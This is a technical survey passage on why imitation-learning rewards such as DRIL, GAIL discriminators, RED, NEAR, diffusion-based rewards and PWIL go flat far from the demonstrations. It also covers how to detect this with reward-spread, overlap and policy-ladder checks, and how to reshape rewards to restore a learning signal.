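### Disagreement among cloned policies

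*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) derives a reward from several cloned policies, each trained on a different random resample of the demonstrations. These policies tend to agree where they had data and disagree outside that data, so DRIL penalizes the variance of their predictions. Brantley and colleagues found it helpful to reduce the penalty to two values. The learner receives +1 if the variance is below a threshold and −1 if it is above. The threshold is a high quantile of the variance on the demonstrations. Training alternates between updates on this reward and ordinary cloning updates.

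Their theory bounds the learner's shortfall by a coefficient $\kappa$ times a quantity that grows linearly with task length. The coefficient is small if the demonstrator covers some region well and the cloned policies disagree strongly outside it. In a three-state problem where cloning errors grow quadratically, $\kappa$ is at most about 12, however long the task. But the proof assumes an optimiser that always gets close to the lowest possible cost. This is hard for a learner that starts far from the demonstrations, because a reward of −1 throughout the region of disagreement gives it no slope to follow.

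The cloning updates partly compensate for this by pulling the learner towards the demonstrator's actions regardless of the reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank left them out to compare rewards alone, and DRIL then averaged −1,416 on HalfCheetah, the worst result of the seven methods.

The reward can also be flat at its upper value. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) uses DRIL to train policies to drive a simulated car from images, starting from cloned policies. Some learners drew their actions from a Beta distribution, which keeps every command within the valid range. Their variance often stayed below the threshold even when the car drove badly or left the track, so the reward stayed near +1 for most steps. With 20 demonstrations from a Beta demonstrator, the cloned policy scored 794,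 the best policy during DRIL training scored 738, and the final policy scored 267. Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the decline to updates that kept moving the policy away from its cloned start with little guidance from the reward.

Their variance formula shows one way this can happen. The score is $a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a$, where $a$ is the action vector and $\Sigma(s)$ is a matrix describing how the cloned policies' outputs vary in state $s$. The score shrinks as the action gets smaller, so a car that neither steers nor uses its pedals scores zero and earns +1 anywhere, including on the grass.

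Something besides a flat reward probably contributed to the decline. Learners with Gaussian policies fell just as far (in one case from 802 to 218), even though their reward occasionally switched between its two values. Each configuration also had only one main training run.

Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*, replace the two values with a continuous reward, $-\alpha(u - \bar u)$, where $u$ is the current disagreement, $\bar u$ its recent average and $\alpha$ a positive constant. With one demonstration per task and a policy initialised by cloning, their version scored 1,690 on HalfCheetah, against 708 for cloning and 277 for their implementation of the two-valued reward. On Hopper the scores were 1,140, 704 and 244. They hypothesise that the smoother reward makes it easier to find the direction of lower disagreement.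 The experiment doesn't isolate smoothness, because the new reward, unlike the old one, also averages about zero.

The average matters because it affects how long episodes last. An earlier version of the reward was never positive, and in a pole-balancing task the learner quickly left the permitted area to end the episode and stop the penalties. If an episode can end early, a reward that is the same at every step still produces a gradient, but that gradient only pushes the learner toward longer or shorter episodes.

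### Similarity to the demonstrations and to oneself

GMMIL scores each state-action pair by its average similarity to the demonstrated pairs, minus its average similarity to the learner's own pairs. A kernel function measures the similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, the first average falls off like the bump in the previous section's worked example, so it is almost zero far from the demonstrations.

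The second average does not fade with distance from the demonstrations, because it compares the learner with itself. In that example, the learner has mean $m = 3$ and standard deviation 0.5, and the kernel has width 0.5. The self-similarity term then gives the rewards a standard deviation of 0.14, about 75 times what the bump provides at that distance. Yet the term adds nothing to the gradient for $m$, because it is symmetric about the learner's mean, so samples at 2.5 and 3.5 get the same reward from it. A team that monitored only the spread of the rewards would see a healthy value even though the learner was not moving.

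If training could also change the learner's standard deviation, the self-similarity term would make the learner spread out in both directions, and some samples might eventually land near the demonstrations. This fits the idea that evolving rewards encourage exploration. The benefit varies in practice. When Arulkumaran and Lillrank let their tuning procedure switch the term off, it did so in half of the environments. GMMIL performed best overall among the newer methods they tested, but it compares every learner pair with every demonstrated pair and used over 10 gigabytes of memory, roughly ten times as much as the others.

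### Three formulas for a discriminator reward

GAIL's discriminator is a classifier that outputs the probability $D$ that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Far from the demonstrations, a good discriminator outputs a $D$ close to zero. The learner's reward there depends on which formula the designer applies to $D$. Three are common: $-\log(1-D)$, $\log D$, and their sum, $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The sum equals the logit $h$, the network's raw output before a sigmoid converts it into a probability.

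| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | Logit $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −13.8 |

As $D$ goes to zero, $-\log(1-D)$ approaches $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the network's raw output, and becomes nearly flat. The other two rewards approach $h$ itself, so they still vary as much as $h$ does. Raising $D$ from one in a million to one in ten thousand increases the first reward by 0.0001 and the other two by 4.6.

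In the worked example, suppose the demonstrations also have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the discriminator is optimal. At $m = 3$ its logit is $18 - 12x$. At the learner's mean, $D = 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is almost zero. If the logit is used as the reward instead, a sample half a unit closer to the target than the learner's mean has a reward 6 higher, which gives the learner a strong signal in the right direction.

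Episode length also complicates the choice of reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank point out that $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive and so favours survival, while $\log D$ is always negative and favours ending the episode early. They use the logit for GAIL because it can take either sign, but it is positive only when $D$ exceeds one half. At $D = 0.000001$, both the logit and $\log D$ give a reward of about $-13.8$ per step, so if a beginner's episodes can end early, the easiest way for it to improve its return may be to end them sooner, for example by falling over.

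Some discriminators output an unbounded score instead of a probability. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) train one on humanoid walking to output +1 for reference motion and −1 for the learner's. The reward is proportional to $\max[0,\, 1 - (d-1)^2/4]$, where $d$ is the score. This is zero when $d \le -1$, so the learner receives no imitation reward when the discriminator gives its motion the target score of −1. The robot also receives a reward for the walking task itself, which can still guide it.

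In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) define the reward as the RED score multiplied by a discriminator's probability that the pair is the demonstrator's (one minus the paper's $D$). They use the RED score as a measure of how far to trust the discriminator, to mask rewards off the demonstrator's support, where the discriminator may be unreliable. The paper reports better performance and stability than its baselines on a range of control tasks.

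The mask removes the signal for a learner that starts outside the support. If both factors are 0.001, their product is a millionth. The paper proves that the combined reward off the support shrinks with more demonstrations at least as fast as the quicker of its two factors. This helps distinguish good behaviour from bad, but it hurts a learner that has only bad behaviour to compare. Wang and colleagues recognise that even an ordinary discriminator gives tiny, uninformative rewards when it is confident and the learner differs greatly from the demonstrator. Multiplying those rewards by a second small number cannot fix this. Adding the two rewards would be less restrictive, but it did noticeably worse in their preliminary experiments.

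### Where the discriminator has seen no data

The logit in the worked example was informative because the optimal discriminator used the exact ratio of the two densities. At $x = 3$ the demonstrator's density is tens of millions of times lower than at its peak, so no realistic set of demonstrations includes a sample there. A discriminator trained on samples therefore has only the learner's samples near 3. Any very negative logit fits them, and the training loss is almost the same at −15 as at −20. Differences in the logit among the learner's attempts then come largely from the network's initial weights, architecture and regularisation. On a line, even a crude classifier's logit would probably increase towards the demonstrations, but the state of a simulated humanoid can have over a hundred dimensions, and changes along most of them don't help the learner.

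*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness and proposes a reward without a discriminator. A discriminator learns to separate the demonstrations only from the learner's current behaviour, and each policy update can take the learner into states the discriminator wasn't trained on. Its output there is often arbitrary, so a reward that varies may still be misleading.

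Diwan and colleagues tested this on adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method derived from GAIL for simulated bodies and robots. AMP needs no recorded actions because its discriminator scores short stretches of motion. They trained a humanoid to walk using 74 motion clips, stopped updating the policy at various points, and continued training only the discriminator.

In one experiment, the discriminator was retrained against policies frozen after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples. Each time, it reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations. Its output on the learner's motion dropped to zero, and its gradient with respect to its input vanished too. The policy gradient doesn't use that input gradient directly, but if the output barely changes from one motion to the next, all attempts earn about the same reward.

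In another experiment, they held the policy fixed after 2, 5 and 10 million samples and continued training the existing discriminator. The rewards for the fixed policy varied widely across attempts. They varied less for policies with more training, which is consistent with their view that the discriminator becomes more reliable as the learner approaches the demonstrator.

In another test, Diwan and colleagues moved demonstrated samples away from the data by increasing amounts and recorded the discriminator's output. On average the output fell with distance, as a useful reward should, but its scatter at any given distance was large compared with the mean.

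In their survey of learning from demonstrations, Li and colleagues call the first of these failures discriminator saturation. Early in training, when the learner's motion is very different from the reference, the discriminator quickly becomes overconfident. It classifies everything correctly, its gradients approach zero, and the learner gets no informative reward. They consider the problem worst in difficult environments such as rough terrain or object manipulation, where useful exploration is already rare. The remedies they name replace the classifier's objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance.

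Saturation is only a risk, however, since AMP learned to walk in the same paper, with about the same pose error as NEAR. In normal training, the discriminator gets only a few updates before the policy changes, whereas the retraining experiment held the policy fixed while the discriminator caught up. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the changing inputs in normal training may prevent perfect discrimination, but they leave the question open. Their setup may also have helped, because every episode began in a state from the motion data, which gave even an untrained humanoid some overlap with the demonstrator.

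### The rewards side by side

The discriminator entries assume that the discriminator has become confident. "Flat" describes the reward at each step, so returns can still differ if some episodes end early.

| Reward | Far from the demonstrations | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 support indicator | Flat at 0 | Discrete actions and a start in or near demonstrated states |
| RED | Falls towards 0, sooner with a larger $\sigma$ | A predictor fitted once and a choice of $\sigma$; a cloned start on HalfCheetah and Ant |
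| SQIL | Flat at 0 for all of the learner's own steps | Recorded actions, an off-policy value method and experience that connects to demonstrated states |
| DRIL, two values | Flat at −1, or at +1 where the cloned policies happen to agree | Recorded actions, several cloned policies, a threshold and continued cloning updates |
| DRIL, continuous | Varies as far as the disagreement does | Recorded actions, several cloned policies and a running average |
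| GMMIL with a Gaussian kernel | Similarity to demonstrations near 0; self-similarity varies but gives no direction towards them | A kernel width and comparisons with all stored pairs |
| Discriminator, $-\log(1-D)$ | Flat at 0 | A discriminator that trains alongside the learner |
| Discriminator, $\log D$ or logit | Strongly negative; varies, but possibly at random | The same, plus care with episodes that can end early |
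| Discriminator, clipped score | Exactly 0 at or below the learner's training target | The same, usually with a task reward |
| Support-weighted adversarial | Near 0 if either factor is | Both a RED predictor and a discriminator |

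## How to recognise a lost learning signal

A team can detect a flat reward with little effort, mostly before training begins, using the demonstrations, the reward code and some runs of the untrained learner. The useful measurements are the spread of the learner's rewards, its distance from the demonstrations, the rewards for a series of increasingly good policies and, for sampled text, the share of prompts whose attempts all get the same score.

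### The spread of the untrained learner's rewards

One check is to run the untrained learner several times from the same start state or prompt and record the standard deviation of the raw rewards as well as their mean. Pooling different starts would add variation that the learner's actions don't cause, and using rewards that GRPO has already rescaled would hide a small spread.

Razin and colleagues took this measurement on seven text-generation datasets, with ten answers per prompt. They excluded prompts whose mean reward was already above 0.9 and took the 10th percentile of the remaining standard deviations. The lower that percentile was, the worse training on the reward did compared with supervised training. Three datasets had many prompts with a low mean reward and almost no spread. One of them asks for a one-sentence description of a table, and the untrained model often just continued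 the input text. Seven datasets are a small sample, but the check requires little sampling per prompt.

The same experiments are a reason to measure the learning signal before tuning. On a question-answering dataset with many flat prompts, the default settings reached a training reward of 0.101. With learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher, the reward ended at 0.053 or less.

If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). It takes about 300 straight failures to bring that limit down to 1%, so a few hundred simulator runs are worth the time for a single start state, such as the arm's resting pose.

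Gradient size is a poor substitute for the spread of the rewards when checking for a lost learning signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems, each of which a model had got either right in all 512 attempts or wrong in all 512. The updates came mainly from the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference model. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) reports gradient norms for its own method and for IQ-MPC, an adversarial method. On Reacher Hard, where a simulated two-joint arm has to touch a small target, the paper's method did better than IQ-MPC, although its mean gradient norm was 0.012 and IQ-MPC's was 11.3.

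### Distance from the demonstrations

Overlap can be measured by comparing two sets of distances, after rescaling each state variable by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. The first set contains the distance from each demonstrated step to the nearest step in a different demonstration, since neighbouring steps of the same run are always close. The second contains the distance from each of the learner's steps to the nearest demonstrated step. If 95% of the first set are below 0.4 and the second are mostly around 6, the learner is well outside the support.

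A classifier gives a second estimate of the overlap. It is trained on equal numbers of learner and demonstrator steps to tell the two apart, then tested on whole runs that it did not train on. The best possible classifier has accuracy $A = 1 - o/2$, where $o$ is the probability mass that the two distributions share. A real classifier does no better than that, so computing $2(1-A)$ from its measured accuracy tends to overestimate the overlap.

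Accuracy stops being informative when the problem becomes serious, because it is already close to 100%. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 0.5, the best possible accuracy is 84% when the means are 1 apart, 99.87% when they are 3 apart and 99.99997% when they are 5 apart. A test on 1,000 steps would show one or two errors at a distance of 3 and none at 5, although the gradients differ by a factor of five million. The distance to the nearest demonstration keeps growing, so it can distinguish the two cases.

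The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If the operator's recordings contain sensor noise that the simulator lacks, a classifier may reach 100% accuracy on a learner that is physically very close to the demonstrations. For language models, a similar measure is the share of likely next tokens that the learner and demonstrator have in common.

### A ladder of better policies

A reward that varies must also be higher for better behaviour. One can check this by using the reward to score runs from policies of increasing quality. These policies can be snapshots taken during cloning, or a demonstrator program with less and less random noise added to its actions.

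Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, propose a version for rewards that change during training and call it the BC graph, after behavioural cloning:

1. Clone a policy from plenty of demonstrations and save a run every few iterations.
2. Train the reward estimator as in real imitation, with a single demonstration on one side and the saved runs, in order, in place of the learner's behaviour. Keep a copy of the estimator at each stage.
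3. Score each saved run with the estimator from the same stage, and plot that score against the run's true reward in the environment.

The proposed reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's density to the learner's. Each density is modelled with a normalising flow, a neural network that outputs exact probability densities. Experiments on HalfCheetah compared two flows trained independently with two trained jointly, or coupled. Another test replaced the flows with an ordinary network.

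| Estimator | BC graph on HalfCheetah | Imitation score on HalfCheetah | Average score over five bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled flows | Rises, then drops past the demonstrator's level | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Independent flows | No useful rise | 0.20 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.16 |
| Ordinary network | Good | 0.00 | 0.19 to 0.20 |

A score of 1 is the demonstrator's level, and the ranges cover different versions of each method. The drop in the first graph is a good sign, because the last cloned policies earned more than the demonstrator and so no longer behaved like it, and an imitation reward should be lower for them. Freund and colleagues attribute the poor second graph partly to each flow having to score data unlike its own training set.

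Freund and colleagues warn that a good graph does not guarantee success, citing the ordinary network as an example. They consider a graph that never rises a more reliable sign, since it usually goes with failure. Their averages support this, but on HalfCheetah itself the independent flows, which had the poor graph, did much better than the ordinary network, which had the good one. The graph is best used to find rewards that need a closer look.

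A ladder of cloned policies can mislead. Cloned policies approach the demonstrator along one route, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour that no cloned policy shows. In a real run, the estimator also trains on different data. The reward can also rise at every rung and still be useless at the bottom, as with the bump reward in the worked example, which orders every distance correctly but is almost flat at large distances. For a beginner, the difference between the lowest two rungs is what matters, and it has to be large relative to the noise in the reward.

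The graph needs a true measure of performance for its horizontal axis. Outside a simulator, a person can rank the runs instead.

### Prompts whose attempts all score alike

With a right-or-wrong reward, a prompt gives no signal when all its attempts succeed or all fail. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the expected share of useful prompts is therefore $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For $p = 0.001$ and $G = 8$, this is 0.8%, and a batch of 64 such prompts contains no success about 60% of the time. With 64 attempts per prompt, 6% of prompts would contain a success, but this would require eight times as many attempts.

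Hou (2026) used this arithmetic in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* to plan a training run on school mathematics. With instructions but no worked examples in the prompt, a small model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so a run of 6,400 groups would have produced about 40 useful ones. Three worked examples raised the rate to 18.3%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 80% of groups are useful.

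The real share was lower at the start of Hou's two main runs, where 23 of the 32 groups in a batch had mixed results in one run and 14 in the other. This is probably partly because questions differ in difficulty. Prompts that the model always or never solves give no signal, but a set of them can have the same average success rate as a set of moderately hard prompts. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore overestimates the useful share, so it is safer to count the groups with mixed results.

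The count should continue during training because a single batch is a poor guide. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) plot the share of prompts with unequal rewards over the course of training and call it the effective gradient ratio. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), where a language model acts in simulated household tasks, the share of groups with equal rewards averaged 42% but moved between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next.

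All-wrong and all-right groups need to be counted separately because they call for opposite responses. *Composition-RL* (2026) tracked a four-billion-parameter model during training on a mathematics dataset. The share of prompts it always solved rose from almost zero to over half within 50 steps and settled around 75%, while the share it never solved was about 5% at step 250. Most prompts had stopped giving a signal because the model had learned them.

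Large differences between random seeds are another sign of rare successes. Hou also trained with the bare question as the prompt, where the model started at 0.23% accuracy. Each batch of 256 answers contained 0.6 correct ones on average, so what the model learned depended on a few lucky answers. After 80 steps, one run reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%.

A model that fails every attempt at a prompt may still be close to solving it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, observed hard prompts that stayed unsolved for many steps and then suddenly yielded a correct answer. They record the step of the first correct answer for each prompt, which shows progress that an average can hide. Rewards cannot show which prompts are close, because they are all zero until that step. But on prompts the model solved soon afterwards, it was more uncertain about the next token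 in the opening part of its failed answers than it was on other prompts. The evidence that this uncertainty predicts the progress of whole batches is weaker. Of two continuations from the same checkpoint, the one with more early uncertainty newly solved 120 training prompts on average, and the other 118.

Equal rewards do not explain every case of slow improvement either. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 prompts in this analysis contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

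### Telling it apart from other failures

Several other problems also leave a learner stuck, or make a healthy reward look flat.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards nearly equal within each start; learner far from every demonstration | Flat reward from lack of overlap | Compare the lowest rungs of the ladder |
| Most prompts all wrong; seeds disagree widely | Successes too rare | Read the answers, then sample more per prompt |
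| Most prompts all right | Tasks too easy | Look at the mean reward and try harder prompts |
| Value gap stays large; rewards become flat as the discriminator trains | Overpowerful discriminator | Rescore the same attempts with earlier copies of the discriminator |
| Return follows episode length | Reward favours long or short episodes | Train with a constant reward of the same sign |
| Reward rises but true performance does not | Misleading reward | Select the best of many attempts by reward and grade it independently |
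| Demonstrations earn little, or reward and test score are identical | Bug | Run known good and bad behaviour through both scoring routines |

The value gap is used with methods such as IQ-MPC, which have a value function $Q$ in place of a discriminator. It is the mean of $Q$ on the demonstrator's steps minus its mean on the learner's, and it should shrink towards zero as the learner improves. Li and colleagues plot it for IQ-MPC on Reacher Hard, where it stayed large throughout training. A gradient penalty, which limits how steeply $Q$ can change between the two kinds of data, stopped the gap from growing without bound but did not close it.

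The gap has been attributed to an overpowerful discriminator, but any learner that fails to imitate will leave one. Rescoring the learner's old attempts helps to show whether the discriminator is the cause. If earlier copies of the discriminator gave those attempts clearly different rewards and the latest copy gives them all the same reward, the discriminator has become too good. It may also be telling the learner from the demonstrator by an irrelevant difference. In a running task with camera images, IQ-MPC had this problem when the images came from a demonstrator trained on joint positions and velocities, but did well when the demonstrator had learned from images.

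When a reward favours long episodes, a higher return can look like progress. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states, in which the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Under the reward $-\log(1-D)$, with a converged discriminator and a discount of 0.99, that route earns 1.78. A learner that returns once to state 1 before finishing earns 2.44. The paper also notes that a reward with a fixed sign can give good results in some tasks without any demonstrations. If a constant reward trains the learner just as well, the imitation reward has contributed nothing.

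To study a misleading reward, Hou rewarded a model only for putting its answer in the right format. The model reached a format rate of 97%, but its accuracy was 23% to 26%, compared with 44% for training on correct answers. Choosing the best of 32 answers by format before training would have exposed the problem, because it gave 21.3% accuracy, hardly more than the 20.9% of a single answer. However, this test is too strict when the errors are random. When a grader was wrong 10% of the time, selection lost 43% of its possible gain, while training lost little or nothing.

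Hou also had a bug that looked like a misleading reward. The validation code reused the training reward, so for runs rewarded for format, it reported the format rate, close to 100%, as accuracy. Scoring the test set with separate code fixed it. *Selective Rollout* had to avoid a similar error when counting groups with equal rewards. Its method stops some episodes at step 10, but most successes come between steps 15 and 25, so the stopped episodes all record zero, even if they would have succeeded later. The arm's rewards would look just as flat if its time limit were shorter than the time a reach takes.

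## Reshaping the reward so that it guides from far away

When a learner is far from the demonstrations and its reward is flat, the easiest remedy is usually to reshape the reward. The options range from deleting one function in the reward code to fitting a new model before every policy update.

### Removing or moving the squashing function

Many imitation rewards, including RED's, have the form $\exp(-\sigma L)$ for an error $L$, so they are almost flat far from the demonstrations. If the designer uses $-\sigma L$ instead, with $\sigma = 5$, attempts at $L = 2$ and $L = 3$ receive rewards of −10 and −15 rather than two numbers close to zero, and the learner can use that difference.

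In the worked example, the learner draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 0.5, and the demonstrations are at 0. Removing the exponential from the bump of width 0.5 leaves a reward of $-2x^2$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $m$ then has size $4m$, which is 20 at $m = 5$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for the bump.

The unsquashed reward has no lower limit, so one very bad attempt can hide the differences between the others. Suppose seven attempts earn between −8 and −12 and an eighth earns −1,000. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about 330, the seven ordinary attempts end up within about 0.01 of each other. The reward is also never positive, which favours short episodes. Removing the exponential only exposes the differences that $L$ already contains, and far from the demonstrations, RED's may be arbitrary.

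A compromise is to keep the exponential but scale it to the learner's current error. Since the slope at error $L$ is steepest when $\sigma = 1/L$, a designer can set $\sigma$ to $1/\bar L$, where $\bar L$ is the running average of the learner's own errors. The reward $\exp(-L/\bar L)$ is then 0.37 for an average attempt and 0.41 for one with 10% less error, whether the average is 2 or 200. Since this reward no longer shows overall progress, the designer needs to plot the raw error separately.

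### A wide reward first, a narrow one later

Another way to keep a bounded reward is to widen it. With the bump $\exp(-x^2/(2w^2))$, the size of the gradient in the worked example is

$$\left|\frac{dJ}{dm}\right| = \frac{w\,m}{(w^2+0.25)^{3/2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(w^2+0.25)}\right).$$

| Width $w$ | $m = 5$ | $m = 3$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
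| 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

When the learner is far away, a width of about 0.7 times the distance gives the steepest gradient, so the width should shrink as the learner improves. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, a fixed width of 3 takes the learner from $m = 5$ to $m = 0.5$ in about 310 updates. Each further tenfold reduction in $m$ takes over 200 updates, compared with 16 at a width of 0.5.

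Rescaling the rewards would remove most of that difference. At $m = 0.5$, the gradient divided by the reward's standard deviation is about 1.6 for the wide bump and 1.7 for the narrow one. Narrowing matters more when the reward also contains noise or a second term of fixed size, because either can outweigh the small differences a wide bump produces near the target.

The width also matters when the demonstrations show more than one way to do the task. If half of them are at −1 and half at +1, the sum of two bumps of width 3 has a single peak at 0, where there are no demonstrations. The sum has two peaks only when the width is below 1.

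### NEAR

NEAR, the method that Diwan and colleagues propose as an alternative to a discriminator, applies both ideas to simulated humanoids. It learns its reward from recorded state transitions before the policy starts training:

1. Take a demonstrated transition $x$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to get $x'$. There are 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01, each about 14% smaller than the one before.
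2. Train a network $e(x', \sigma)$, called the energy, so that its gradient at $x'$ points back towards the clean data: $\nabla e(x',\sigma) \approx (x - x')/\sigma^2$. This is denoising score matching. Many demonstrations could have produced the same $x'$, and the average of these arrows is the slope of the log-density of the noisy data.
3. Freeze the network and use its output as the reward, with the sign chosen so that a higher energy means closer to the demonstrations.
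4. Start reinforcement learning at the widest noise level and record the average return of the first few updates. If the return later rises by a set percentage, switch to the next narrower level. If it falls by the same percentage, switch back to a wider one.

The wide noise levels give the network training data far from the demonstrations, which a discriminator and RED's predictor lack. The energy is a log-density, so it doesn't flatten as the density does. Diwan and colleagues then subtract a recent average of the learner's reward, divide by 10 and apply a hyperbolic tangent, which bounds the reward around the learner's current level.

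They describe the levels as progressively narrower functions, but their implementation uses one network for all of them and divides its output by $\sigma$. Switching to the next level therefore multiplies the raw reward by 1.17 and never changes which of two motions scores higher. For a single demonstrated point in many dimensions, a network that fits all levels in this form should learn a reward that falls roughly in proportion to distance from that point. In effect, the switching rule gives this unsquashed distance more weight as the learner improves.

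The table gives the average pose error in metres over five runs for NEAR, NEAR with its noise level fixed at about 9.2, and adversarial motion priors (AMP). All three used only the learned reward.

| Motion (number of clips) | NEAR | NEAR, fixed level | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | not tested | 0.32 |
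| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 1.38 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | not tested | 0.41 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | not tested | 0.58 |

NEAR matched the demonstrator's smoothness more closely on four of the six tasks, but its pose error was clearly worse with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of the data, while a discriminator only has to classify. Switching levels made little difference for walking or running. It helped with the crane pose, although the fixed-level runs there varied widely (standard deviation 0.8).

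At the later, narrower levels, the return often dropped after a switch. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to attempts that fall outside the region where the new energy is well defined. The sudden change of scale may also contribute, because the levels share a network. Diwan and colleagues suggest that a linear noise scale or softer switching might help.

These experiments don't test a start outside the demonstrator's support, because every episode began in a recorded state.

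### Frozen diffusion models as rewards

*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the switching rule by using several noise levels at once. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on recorded motion and then freezes the model. To score a new motion $x$, it mixes $x$ with known noise $\epsilon$ and uses the model to predict that noise. The reward is high when the prediction is accurate.

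In the worked example this error can be calculated exactly. Let the noisy sample be $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the share of the original signal. If all the demonstrations are exactly at 0, an ideal model treats the whole sample as noise, and its squared error is

$$(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,x^2 .$$

This is the squared distance to the demonstrations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. A real model approximates it only on inputs like those in its training data. Adding enough noise to a distant motion makes it resemble those inputs, so Mu and colleagues expect the guidance to remain reliable far from the demonstrations.

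According to *ExpertGen* (2026), the method then converts the error into a bounded reward, which could flatten the signal again. A constant in the formula controls the reward's scale, according to *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026). If that constant doesn't suit the size of a beginner's errors, the reward may be nearly flat for the beginner.

Mu and colleagues report motion quality comparable to the best adversarial methods. Since the reward model is frozen, it can't become overconfident about a particular learner, and the same model can serve many tasks. Similar designs are also used for robots. *ExpertGen* applies the same kind of reward to short sequences of robot actions and adds a task reward, and *PFM-HR* (2026) uses a frozen generative model of single poses to help humanoids track reference motions.

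A frozen reward of this kind measures how typical a motion is. It doesn't push the learner to reproduce everything in the recordings, so a policy that repeats one common movement can score well.

### Transport distances

Transport distances compare the learner's behaviour with the demonstrations as a whole. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) proposes an algorithm, PWIL, that treats each demonstrated step as a hole of equal size and each of the learner's steps as a pile of earth. At every step, the algorithm moves the new pile into the nearest holes that still have room, and the distance moved is the cost. Full holes can't be used again, so the learner can't keep earning rewards for the same demonstrated step. Finding the best plan would require knowing the whole episode in advance, so PWIL uses this greedy plan instead, and its total cost is an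 upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

PWIL trained a simulated humanoid to run using one demonstration, reduced to every twentieth step. Its average score was above 7,000, where 5,000 corresponds to standing. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the adversarial method in the comparison, did poorly on the humanoid even after an extensive search for good settings, although it learned faster than PWIL on three simpler tasks.

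PWIL's reward is still flat far from the data, because it is an exponentially decreasing function of the cost. If the learner differs from its matched demonstrations by a typical 0.1 standard deviations in each dimension, it earns about 3.0 per step. At one standard deviation it earns 0.03, and at two, 0.0002. Some of the early guidance probably comes from filling the learner's memory with demonstrated steps at the maximum reward before training, as SQIL also does. Without this step, performance fell significantly on Walker and Ant. Performance also fell when Dadashi and colleagues let each demonstrated step be matched any number of times, which turns the method into a support-based reward, and when they stopped rescaling each dimension of the distance.

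A Wasserstein critic is a network that provides the reward in place of a hand-chosen distance. It is trained to give a high average output on demonstrations and a low one on the learner's behavior, with no target values. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica et al., 2022) uses one in WASABI, a method for a small four-legged robot. A person carried the robot through each motion by hand, and the recordings contain only the movement of its body, not its joints.

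The WASABI paper compares its method with an AMP-style discriminator whose reward is clipped at zero. On a backflip, WASABI ended at a distance of 477 from the reference and the discriminator at 814, while a robot that stood still scored 878. When the task was to stand up on the hind legs, WASABI scored 351 and the discriminator 678, which was worse than the 494 for standing still. The two methods were much closer on two easier motions. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss function, because WASABI also normalises its rewards and each method had its own settings. For the backflip, for example, WASABI's critic took 16 frames at a time as input and the discriminator took two.

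Normalised rewards are often negative for a robot that has just started training, so it might learn to crash early to avoid collecting more of them. WASABI therefore penalises a crash by $5/(1-\gamma)$, which is 500 at its discount factor of 0.99 and exceeds the negative reward that almost any robot could accumulate by surviving.

The theory behind the critic requires a limit on how steeply its output can change. WASABI only approximates this limit, by penalising large network weights, and its gradient penalty applies only at the demonstrations. The critic's output can therefore still be irregular far from the demonstrations.

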